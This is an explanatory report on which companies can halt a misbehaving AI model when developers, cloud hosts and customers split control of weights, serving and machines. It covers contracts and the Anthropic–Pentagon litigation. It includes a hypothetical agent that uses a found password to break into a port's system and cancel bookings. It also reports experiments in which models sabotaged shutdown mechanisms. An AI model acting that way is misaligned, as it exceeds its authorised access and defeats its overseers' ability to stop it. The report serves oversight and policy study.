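# Who can halt a misbehaving AI model when its developer does not own the computers it runs on

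## Who the parties are and what it means to halt a model

The company that trains a large AI model often does not own the data centre where it runs. Firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, rent much of their computing power from cloud providers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Some cloud providers also run developers' models for their own customers through managed model services such as Amazon Bedrock. If a model hosted by a cloud provider starts to do harm, the people who understand it best may work for a different company from those who can switch off its machines.

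A halt is any deliberate stop to a model's operation, from blocking one account to shutting down every copy. Whether it works depends on who carries it out and what they leave running.

### One request and the companies behind it

Suppose a freight company, the customer, has built an assistant to book space on ships. A clerk asks it to get forty containers from Rotterdam to Lagos by the end of the month. The assistant is an ordinary program that holds the company's passwords and sends text over the internet to a model whenever it needs a decision. The address that receives the text is called an endpoint. The assistant sends a digital key with the text to identify the company's account, so that someone can bill the company, limit its use or cut it off.

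The serving operator is the company whose software handles requests sent to that address. It checks the account, applies limits and filters, passes the text to the model and returns the reply. The developer trained the model and decides on its versions and safeguards. It may also act as the serving operator, or it may leave that work to the cloud provider or the customer.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are stored as files. To run the model, the serving operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised processors and starts a program that uses them to compute replies. A popular model has many copies running at once. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computers can start another, so planning a halt requires knowing who has weight custody: who stores copies, who holds the keys that decrypt them, and who can delete the copies.

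The processors belong to the infrastructure owner, or host. Its administrators start, stop and configure machines through the control plane, a set of systems separate from the machines that run customers' programs. The administrators can shut down a server without seeing what a customer does on it.

The host may rent its building from another company. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a law firm's memorandum, describes colocation companies that lease buildings with electricity to tenants who bring their own servers and rent processing power to research labs. In Marble, North Carolina, for example, Core Scientific converted a former cryptocurrency mine and handed 65 megawatts of capacity to CoreWeave, which owns the AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC*, an entry in a research group's directory of data centres. The entry lists OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT,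 only as a possible user. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* also marks OpenAI's use of a second CoreWeave site, in Georgia, as speculative. Even specialists with satellite images cannot always tell whose models run in a building, and someone with an urgent complaint about a model is unlikely to do better.

The parties may also be in different countries. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a request can start in one country and go to a provider headquartered in a second, which processes it on chips from a vendor in a third, in a data centre in a fourth. An order to stop that is valid where the harm occurs may not bind the company that would have to carry it out. One firm can fill several of these roles, and hosting arrangements differ in how they combine them.

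### The model and the program that acts on its output

The freight company's assistant is an agent, meaning a model connected to a program that can take actions, such as running code or placing orders. Perez (2026) separates the two parts in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems. A model asked to send an email only produces a request to send it, and the program that holds the email account does the sending.

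There are at least two things to stop, the model and the freight company's program, and they usually run on different firms' servers. If the serving operator stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the freight company stops its program, the model keeps answering other users. Neither step cancels bookings the program has already made.

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model's output, the program's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Those who usually control these places range from the model's provider and the customer to the cloud operator, the chip maker or a regulator, and the electricity utility. Perez names the model's provider as the controller of the model's servers, which fits a developer with its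 own data centre. On rented machines, the host can stop those servers too, and the developer may be able to stop them only through tools that the host supplies.

### From blocking an account to cutting the power

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out measures for developers who discover a danger after release, ranging from blocking individual users to powering off the machines and destroying the model. They covered models to which the developer or another upstream party controls access, and left out models with published weights, for which they considered such restrictions largely unenforceable. The table below adapts their list to a model on somebody else's computers.

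| Halt | What it does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account | The serving operator refuses one customer's requests | The model for all other customers; the blocked customer's own program, which may turn to another account or another model |
| Throttle | The serving operator caps the number of requests in a given time | Everything, more slowly |
| Disable a feature | The serving operator withdraws a function, such as web browsing or code execution | The model's ordinary answers; tools that the customer has connected itself |
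| Revoke a model | The serving operator removes access to a model or version, while the weights stay stored | Other versions; copies at other hosts; isolated deployments, which are copies in a customer's closed environment that the developer cannot reach |
| Stop running jobs | An administrator ends the processes or shuts down the servers | Agents' programs on other servers; stored weights remain ready for a restart |
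| Lock or delete weights | The holder of the keys or files disables decryption or erases the files | Copies already loaded into memory; copies stored elsewhere |
| Cut power | The building's operator or the utility disconnects the machines | Copies in other buildings; agents' programs elsewhere |

Revocation differs from suspension, in which a host temporarily cuts off a customer under their contract. The difference is greater when the customer is the developer, because the suspension can cut off everyone who reaches the model through that host's machines, including people who have never heard of the host.

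Throttling can still leave a customer with substantial access to a model. Ansari reports that Anthropic's published limits allow 50 requests a minute for customers in the first tier and 4,000 for those in the fourth. Moving a customer from the fourth tier to the first would cut its maximum traffic by almost 99 per cent but still allow 72,000 requests a day. That cut may be enough when the harm depends on volume, as with mass-produced disinformation, but it does little against an agent that needs only a few steps to break into a computer.

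Disabling a feature may not stop an agent, because a program that loses one tool may retry, substitute another or take a different route, as Perez notes. A customer who can fine-tune a model (train it further) may also be able to remove restraints that the developer trained into the weights. Ansari argues that filters, account limits and suspensions that the serving operator applies from outside the model can survive such tampering, unless the adversary also controls the platform.

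Locking a model's weights prevents a restart, but to halt the model, somebody also has to stop the running jobs. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a data key encrypts the contents of a disk, and a master key in a separate service protects the data key. An administrator who disables the master key makes it unusable almost at once, but resources that are already unlocked keep working until they next need it, according to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*. While a disk stays attached to a running server, the server's hardware keeps the data key and continues reading and writing, as AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains. The lock takes effect only once someone detaches the disk. A model that is answering requests already has its weights in memory, so it may hardly need the disk.

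A landlord with no access to the software can halt a model only by cutting the power. This also stops other tenants' work, and Perez warns that it may corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards. Like every other kind of halt, it does not undo messages already sent or payments already made.

The table is not a scale from less safe to more safe. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a full shutdown can break the applications that other firms have built on a model, and in some industries could lead to deaths. They suggest keeping access open for a list of approved critical customers, but an attacker who takes over an approved account would also keep access.

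Ansari finds commercial versions of throttling, suspension and the retirement of model versions at AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is some evidence that these measures are ready to use. But companies normally retire models on a timetable, with advance notice to customers. Giving customers weeks to move to a newer model does not show that a company can withdraw a model in an hour.

### Four conditions for a halt

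A party can halt a model only if it has technical access to a working control, the legal right to use it, knowledge that something is wrong, and the willingness to act. Perez observes that in agentic systems the party with authority may lack the technical means, the party that sees the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from continued operation has little reason to interrupt it.

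Suppose the freight company's agent can't find space on any ship. It comes across a port operator's password in an old email, logs in, and starts canceling other firms' bookings.

A developer may lack the technical access to halt a model even when it has the right to. Suppose the freight company runs the model as an isolated deployment. A worried employee sends the developer the logs, and the developer wants to end the use, as the licence entitles it to. The developer can write to the company, but it has no connection through which to shut the model down itself.

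If the model runs on rented machines instead, the host may lack the legal right to halt it. In this version, the port operator sends the host proof of the intrusion, and the host's head of security is ready to shut down the servers. But the contract allows suspension only for unpaid bills or attacks on the host's own network. The host can stop the model but may owe damages if it does.

In another version, the developer runs the endpoint. It could block the account in seconds, its terms allow this, and it would be willing to do so. But it does not know about the cancellations. Nothing flagged them as they passed through, and the developer has no record of them because the freight company has zero data retention, an arrangement under which the serving operator does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request. A host would usually know even less. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024)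 write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that computing providers have billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, but cannot check the finer details of a workload without access to the customer's code and data.

The remaining party is the freight company, which owns the agent, reads its logs and could switch it off from a laptop. But it is Friday afternoon and the containers finally have their places, so the manager decides to wait until Monday to investigate.

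Willingness is the hardest of the four to secure in advance, because a halt immediately hurts whoever orders it. A developer, for example, may anger customers and lose them to a competitor. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) treat this as an institutional problem. They argue that a technical control protects nobody unless identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to use it. They ask companies to name the person who can stop a system and to show that someone has used or tested the stop. This is a sensible demand of hosts as well as developers. The element of time can be measured as the time to halt, which runs from the first harmful action to confirmation that the model has stopped.

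A single firm does not have to meet all four conditions. The port operator can supply the knowledge while the host supplies the access, and Perez notes that a regulator could order a company to use a control that the regulator does not have. Acting on another party's request creates a new weakness, because an impostor can shut down a rival's service if the company able to halt the model obeys any plausible request. That company therefore has to verify both who is asking and whether they are authorized to ask.

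### Misbehaviour and misuse

Nobody told the freight company's agent to break into the port's system. This was misbehaviour because the model's output led to a harmful act that the customer had not asked for. If the manager had ordered the cancellations, it would have been misuse, with a person using the model as a tool. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish misuse from risks that originate in the model, such as deception.

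The difference determines what needs to be stopped. Misuse comes from a customer, so blocking the account removes the source without affecting other customers. The company that controls the account, usually the serving operator, is therefore in the best position to act. Its main concern is that the same person will come back under another name.

Misbehaviour may come from the weights, which are the same in every running copy of a model version. If so, whatever led one agent to use a stolen password could lead another to do the same at a different company. Blocking the freight company would then stop one instance but leave the others running with the same fault. The developer is normally the party that can judge whether a version is defective and ask every host to withdraw it. A single host can stop only the copies on its own machines.

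*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the developer knows the model best but lacks the full context of each action a customer takes with it. A developer looking at a list of cancelled bookings may not know whether the freight company was entitled to cancel them, while the port operator knows immediately.

A misbehaving model may also resist being halted. Perez reviews experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's message. The situations were contrived, and Perez cautions that they do not show how common such behaviour is. In a separate test built on realistic, harmless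 scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 per cent, among the lowest of the misbehaviours measured. Even that rate is a good reason not to rely on the model's cooperation, which makes the host's blunt controls more valuable, provided that the agent has no password to the control plane.

In the first hour of an incident, the companies involved may not know whether someone is misusing the model or the model itself is at fault. Some cases are mixed. For example, a stranger without an account can misuse the model by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. Blocking the affected account is usually a reasonable first move, since it is quick and disrupts only one customer. Whoever blocks the account should tell the developer straight away, because the same behaviour at a second, unconnected customer would suggest a problem in the weights. The developer and every host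 would then have to consider revoking the model.

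## Who holds the weights and can stop the model in each hosting arrangement

Whether a developer can revoke a model alone or has to ask another company depends mostly on who holds the weights and who runs the serving software. Five hosting arrangements cover most cases. A popular model is often hosted under several of them at once, so stopping it everywhere requires action by several companies, some of which may never have dealt with each other.

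### The developer rents the machines

In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents servers and runs its own service on them. AWS's *Data protection*, a page in the Bedrock documentation, describes a shared responsibility model in which AWS protects the infrastructure and customers keep control of the content they put on it. Here the developer is the customer, and the weights are part of its content.

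The developer keeps the weights in rented storage, normally encrypted, and decides who may decrypt them. It can leave its master key in the host's key service, which is convenient, or keep the key on its own hardware, so the host cannot use the files it stores. Either way, the developer can block an account, revoke a version or end running jobs without asking anyone. But it needs a working login to the host's control plane to shut down servers, and it may lose that access if the host suspends its account or the control plane fails.

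The host can shut down the same servers, but it usually cannot tell which of the developer's thousands of machines run the faulty version, which run an older, harmless one, and which are training something new. A current list from the developer of what each machine is running would let the host halt the faulty version far more precisely. Without that list, the host may have to choose between shutting down everything the developer rents and doing nothing.

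After a shutdown, the developer can restart the model on the same machines if the host allows it, or on another host's machines if it has a copy there. Anthropic gets its computing from at least four companies, so no single one could keep Claude offline. This helps protect customers from outages, but it also makes it harder for a host to restrain a developer that refuses to stop.

### Amazon runs the model: Bedrock

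On Bedrock, the developer hands over a copy of its model and takes no part in running it. AWS keeps a Model Deployment Account for each developer in every region (a geographic group of data centres) where it offers the service. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the developer's software into the account, which AWS calls a "deep copy", and runs it there. The developer cannot access the account, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and replies.

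AWS is both host and serving operator, and it has a complete working copy of the model. Its systems must also be able to use any keys needed to decrypt that copy, or the model could not run. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in Claude, its engineers could not log in to Bedrock to delete the files or disable a key, so they would have to ask AWS. AWS can revoke a model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic would first need time to reach the right person there and convince them.

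Developers may once have had more control over their models on Bedrock. According to older documentation that a user quoted in the AWS re:Post thread *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, each developer uploaded its models to an escrow account, and Bedrock's own account had permission to call them there. If a developer could delete its upload, it might have been able to withdraw a model without AWS's help. AWS now runs its own copy in its own account.

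Each region has a separate account, so a full revocation has to take effect in all of them. Some customers also turn on cross-region inference, which lets Bedrock process a request outside the region where it was sent. If someone stopped the model only in the region where the freight company has its account, the company's agent might still get answers from machines on another continent.

The customer can also block a model for its own users. *Controlling Access to Amazon Bedrock Marketplace Models* (AWS, 2026) describes how an administrator can use a rule called a deny policy to block one model from Bedrock's Marketplace while leaving the others available. The company needs no one else's consent to do this. Other customers can keep using the model, but they remain exposed if it misbehaves.

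Developers can attach conditions to models they do not run. Since September 2026, AWS has offered Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock in GovCloud, its cloud region for American government and regulated customers. Anthropic has designated that model a Covered Model, which brings, on every platform that offers it, extra policies on data retention, safety review and access, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026). On Bedrock, AWS has to carry out those policies. AWS can revoke a model in GovCloud as it can elsewhere on Bedrock, so a government customer does not necessarily have an isolated deployment.

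### Anthropic runs the service and AWS sells it

On 9 June, AWS (2026) announced that customers could use Claude Fable 5 through either Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles billing and authentication (checking who is making a request). The two services would look much alike to the freight company, with the same model and the same monthly bill.

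The hosting arrangements work quite differently in an emergency. On Claude Platform, Anthropic is the serving operator, so it can block the freight company's account or revoke the model directly. AWS could presumably also cut the company off by refusing to authenticate it. That cutoff would not affect customers who buy from Anthropic without going through AWS, because the model would still be running.

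It is less clear that AWS could shut down the machines. AWS advertises Bedrock as the option that keeps data within AWS infrastructure, which suggests that requests to Claude Platform may go to computers elsewhere. If a port operator persuaded AWS to switch off its Claude servers, the freight company's agent might be using servers that AWS does not own. Anthropic must be able to use the weights and keys to run the service, and it can restart the model wherever it has machines.

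The cloud named in a product's title is therefore weak evidence of who holds the model's weights or can stop it. A company that uses Claude in Microsoft Foundry or on Google Cloud should get written confirmation, before a problem arises, of which firm operates the endpoint and whose machines it runs on.

An order that names only one product can also leave the same weights running under another name. AWS described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Claude Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous requests. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of customers. A fault in the weights would be present in both products, but an order to withdraw "Claude Fable 5", followed literally, would leave Mythos 5 running with fewer protections. An order to halt should identify the weights and list every product that uses them.

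### Whether a host can switch off what it cannot read

Hosts increasingly promise that their own staff cannot look inside the machines that run models. A host that makes this promise keeps most of its ability to halt a model, but the promise affects how precisely the host can act and who can restart the model later.

Bedrock loads models and computes their replies with an engine called Mantle. Mantle's zero operator access design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data", according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* shows that both of Bedrock's endpoints use Mantle, so the design covers every model on the service.

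On an ordinary server, an administrator can read a customer's text by logging in remotely and copying the contents of memory, by replacing the serving software with a version that saves every prompt, or by looking in the logs if the software writes prompts there. To prevent this, engineers typically leave remote login out of the system and make each server reject software that lacks an approved signature. They let only operating data, such as error counts and queue lengths, leave the machine. A customer's request stays encrypted until it is inside the server. The administrator can no longer read prompts, but she can still see that the server exists and how busy it is, install another approved version of the software, or shut the server down.

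AWS can still stop a customer from using a model. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, an AWS page, describes zero operator access as Bedrock's security model, with exceptions for abuse detection. It also warns that AWS may suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaches AWS's terms or fails to answer its questions. AWS can refuse an account's requests without reading them. If the port operator brought proof of the intrusion, AWS could cut off the freight company without seeing what its agent wrote, but it would lack a quick way to check the port operator's story.

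Confidential computing encrypts data even while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages in transit, but a program needs readable data in memory. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among customers, can normally copy that memory, so a host that rents machines to a developer could in principle steal the model's weights.

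With confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. When a program starts there, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it using a secret that the manufacturer built in, a step called attestation. The developer's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it sends the key for the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area, and the program decrypts the weights only there. A host that copies the memory gets scrambled data. For a large model, the AI chips and the connections between them need similar protection, since the weights are there most of the time. Researchers have broken some versions of these systems, sometimes with physical access to the machine, so the protection is strong but not absolute.

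The host still supplies the protected area with processor time, memory, a network connection and electricity, and it can withdraw any of them. Designers of confidential computing systems generally promise secrecy and integrity, but not that the host will keep the program running. The owner of the machines can therefore switch them off even without being able to read the weights, though it is easy to expect too much from this.

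A host that rents out bare servers may have to shut down a developer's healthy models along with the faulty one, because encrypted jobs look alike from outside. AWS can more easily single out the faulty model on Bedrock, where it runs the service and has to know which servers hold which model to send requests to them.

Large services are also harder to stop because a program called an orchestrator keeps a set number of copies running and starts a new one when a server fails. If an administrator shuts down servers one at a time, the orchestrator may replace them within minutes. To prevent this, either the serving operator has to set the number of copies to zero, or the host has to block the account from starting new machines before shutting down the old ones.

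Confidential computing has its largest effect on restarting a stopped model. If the developer alone controls the key server, the host cannot restart the model unless the developer releases the key, and the developer cannot restart it on those machines without the host. Either company can therefore prevent a restart on that hardware, which is useful if they disagree about whether a fault is fixed. Withholding the key does not stop copies already in memory, however. On Bedrock, AWS has the software, the weights and the machines, so it could technically restart a model without the developer's agreement, and only a contract or the law could prevent that.

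### Isolated deployment and the Pentagon dispute

In an isolated deployment, the customer or its contractor has a copy of the weights, can decrypt them and controls the serving software. In 2026, the American government and Anthropic fought in two courts over whether the developer keeps any hidden power over such a copy.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using versions named Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth,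 the Secretary of War, announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government's case at first relied heavily on the risk that Anthropic would halt Claude remotely. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a court declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off the Department's use of Claude before or during an operation.

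Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied under oath that Anthropic could stop Claude after delivering it. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, a commentary on the case, he testified that Claude ran in an air-gapped system, with no connection to outside networks, and that Anthropic had no remote access or kill switch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that, by his account, Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Department or a main contractor. After that, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the Department's prompts.

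To update a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces it, because it cannot patch the model as a software company patches a program. Before the new model goes into operational use, cloud providers and the Department test its security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations.

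Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. The ban on mass surveillance was only a term in a contract. Anthropic could object to a forbidden use if it heard of one, but it had no technical means to detect or stop one.

Ramasamy's employer stood to gain from his testimony, so the Department's response is better evidence than his word alone. The Department had access to the systems and every reason to produce proof of a remote connection. Instead, a week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that dropped the claim about shutting off Claude and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". By 27 August, the court could treat Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. The technical question of whether Anthropic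 has access seems settled for these deployments. But in its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) limited its claim to classified environments "under existing arrangements", and another customer could agree to a system that the developer can reach.

The legal question is still open because Hegseth issued designations under two different laws. The California court set aside one, finding that he had exceeded his powers and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard argument on 19 May.

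That court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic had denied having a kill switch, and the majority did not find that one existed. It answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority read it as applying whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberate subversion and deception, and that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions engages in neither.

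The exclusion stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going on in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

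The two courts disagreed about the law, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. A developer has no power over an installed copy but can do a good deal to influence the next one. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The refusals came with the version the agency was using, not from a remote command, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem.

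This kind of influence is nearly useless for an urgent halt. If Anthropic discovered that an installed version of Claude Gov was dangerous, it could warn the Department and offer a replacement, but the Department and the cloud providers would have to test the replacement before anyone could use it. Those tests protect the Department from a sabotaged model, but they would also delay a repair. Anthropic could refuse to supply any more versions, but the dangerous one would keep running. Only whoever runs the closed system can stop the model, whether that is the Department, its contractor, or a cloud provider that owns the machines.

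Customers can act quickly when they want to. On the day of the President's order, the Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration announced that it was immediately suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for federal agencies. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The Department of War, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, gave its own units up to 180 days to remove the company's products. Hegseth wanted a smooth transition to another supplier. These were purchasing decisions, so they do not measure how fast the Department could switch off a model that was doing harm, but they show that a customer with full control over a model may keep it running for months because its staff depend on it.

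### Openly downloadable weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up control of them. Everyone who downloads the files has a usable copy, and the developer has no key it can withhold to prevent its use. If the developer changes its mind, it can take down the files, ask other websites to do the same and warn users. This slows the spread of new copies but does not affect existing ones.

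A company may have trouble keeping an open model off its own systems, even on a single cloud where its administrator has every right to ban it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, and AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization* lists four ways to run R1 or smaller models derived from it on Amazon's cloud. An administrator can set organisation-wide restrictions that cover two of them, the Bedrock Marketplace and the SageMaker service. The restrictions do not apply to a copy that an employee has imported into Bedrock or runs directly on a rented server. DeepSeek cannot cut off these copies either, because they do not depend on its systems.

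A host could search its storage for the published model files by their digital fingerprints, but this would find only exact copies. Further training changes the files, as does compressing the model to fit on cheaper chips, and encryption hides them altogether. The search would therefore catch careless users but miss anyone trying to hide.

Bedrock's engine serves open-weight models alongside GPT and Claude, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*, but revoking a model has a different effect depending on whether its weights are public. If AWS revoked one of OpenAI's closed GPT models, customers would have to find another company with the right to sell it. A competent customer who lost access to gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, could download the files and run the model on a rented server the same afternoon. If that server belonged to AWS and AWS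 knew what was on it, AWS could shut it down too, but the customer could then move to a different host.

If a thief copied the weights of a closed model, neither its developer nor anyone else could recall the copy. This is a strong argument for confidential computing, which keeps the host from reading the weights and so makes the host less likely to become the source of such a copy. However, it also makes the host less able to notice a problem.

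### The parties with the power to act

The table lists who has the technical ability to carry out each grade of halt and who can undo it, though a contract may forbid some of these actions. In every arrangement, the operator of a building can also cut the power to the machines inside it.

| Arrangement | Block one customer | Revoke the model | Stop the machines | Lock or delete stored weights | Restart |
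|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serves its model on rented machines | Developer | Developer | Developer, through the host's control plane; host | Developer; host, for the files in its storage | Developer, on these machines if the host allows it, or at another host |
| Managed model service (Amazon Bedrock) | AWS; the customer, for its own users | AWS; the developer has to ask | AWS | AWS, for its copy | AWS |
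| Developer's service sold through a cloud (Claude Platform on AWS) | Anthropic; presumably AWS, for accounts that it authenticates | Anthropic | Anthropic; the owner of the machines, which may not be AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Isolated deployment | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor; the developer has to ask | Customer or its contractor; a cloud provider that owns the machines | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor |
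| Openly downloadable weights | Whoever serves that copy | Nobody for all copies; each operator for its own | Each operator; its host | Each holder, for its own copy | Anyone with a copy and enough computers |

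## What cloud contracts allow each side to stop

A host that can switch off a model's machines may breach its contract by doing so. Ordinary customers accept the host's standard terms, which give it broad rights to cut them off. The biggest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, and in the most detailed public example the host gave up nearly all of those rights. A host may therefore be in a much stronger legal position to cut off the freight company, which only uses a model, than to cut off the developer of the misbehaving model.

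### The standard terms

AWS's Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or any third party, could damage AWS's systems or another customer's, could expose someone to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS can also suspend a customer for a material breach, an unpaid bill or insolvency.

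The words "any third party" cover the port operator, so AWS could suspend the freight company even though the company's agent broke into a system that has nothing to do with Amazon. AWS would not need a court order or proof that anyone meant harm. It may suspend "any portion or all" of the services, so it could block the company's use of Claude and leave the rest of its account running.

The agreement doesn't mention a model's own conduct, but AWS has little need for such a clause because the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it. AWS could therefore cut off the freight company even though nobody told the agent to enter the port's system.

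The March 2019 Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement for Azure gives narrower grounds for suspension. Microsoft can suspend a customer to prevent unauthorised access to customer data, or because the customer has ignored an infringement claim, failed to pay, or broken the acceptable use policy or other terms. Danger to an outsider is not a ground by itself, but cloud providers' acceptable use policies generally forbid breaking into other people's systems, so the port operator's complaint would probably fall under the acceptable use ground.

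Microsoft also promises to suspend only the minimum necessary part of the service, and only while the reason for the suspension lasts. It gives notice first unless it reasonably believes it has to act immediately. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, part of its product terms, repeats these limits for breaches of the acceptable use policy. The limits work well for a customer who is sending spam, because the breach ends when the spam stops. It is harder to say when the reason for suspending a faulty model has ended, because an agent may be idle for days and still have the same fault.

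Microsoft's Azure terms bar American police departments from using its facial recognition services, and Microsoft can immediately suspend service for a breach. This suspension clause, written specifically for AI, concerns the customer's purpose, so it would not apply if the same software misidentified people for a permitted customer.

Google Cloud may also suspend a project, a group of cloud resources that a customer manages together, without notice if a policy violation creates "an emergency security issue", according to Google's help page. An older Google clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts*, limited such suspensions to the minimum extent and duration and required Google to give the reason as soon as reasonably possible. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy allows it to suspend or terminate the services concerned.

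Google recently made it easier for itself to end a customer's contract. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the versions before and after 2 September. Google previously had to give a customer in material breach 30 days to fix the problem. It can now terminate immediately, on written notice, if it reasonably determines that the breach cannot be cured. An intrusion that has already happened arguably cannot be cured, since nobody can undo it, but the freight company would reply that it has switched the agent off and the breach is over.

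All these clauses allow a host to suspend a customer, but none of them requires it to. The port operator is not a party to any of them. It can send AWS evidence, but it cannot use the Customer Agreement to make AWS act.

### Who pays for a mistaken suspension

Suppose the port operator's evidence is a forgery, sent by a rival of the freight company, and AWS cuts the company off for three days during its busiest month. AWS can keep charging fees during the suspension, and the company gets none of the credits AWS normally gives for poor service. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the services in question over the previous 12 months.

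Microsoft also limits its liability to direct damages, up to 12 months' fees, and excludes business interruption. At Google, a team member reviews appeals and in most cases replies within two business days. A business that books ships by the hour could lose a lot while it waits.

A host with these terms risks little by acting on a reasonable suspicion. This helps in an emergency, when there is no time to gather proof, but it also gives people a reason to send forged complaints. AWS must still act reasonably, and some countries' laws override limits on liability. Customers have sued despite such terms, as the social network Parler did when AWS suspended it in 2021.

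AWS also faces little financial risk if it does nothing. If the port operator sued AWS over the cancelled bookings, the freight company would have to defend AWS and cover its losses, because customers indemnify AWS against outsiders' claims about their use of its services. The indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can pay, so AWS faces more financial risk from a reckless start-up than from a large shipping group.

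A suspension leaves stored data in place, at least at first. If AWS ends a contract without cause, on 30 days' notice, it promises not to delete the customer's content for a further 30 days. It makes no such promise when it terminates for cause. Microsoft may terminate the subscription and delete the data if the customer has not fully dealt with the problem within 60 days of the suspension. The data may include logs of what an agent did and, if the customer is a developer that rents machines, the model's weights. An investigator should ask for copies of the logs well before the 60 days are up.

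### What OpenAI negotiated with CoreWeave

Companies that sell shares to the American public must file certain important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), though they may black out sensitive passages. One such contract is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025. It is the fullest public record of an agreement between a frontier developer and its host about what each can stop.

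The agreement covers "bare metal" infrastructure, meaning whole physical servers on which OpenAI installs and manages its own software. It bars CoreWeave from suspending the service "at any time for any reason", with a few exceptions. CoreWeave may suspend the service to obey a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension, or a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. It may also do so for outages both companies have agreed to, events beyond its control or undisputed unpaid bills, or at OpenAI's request.

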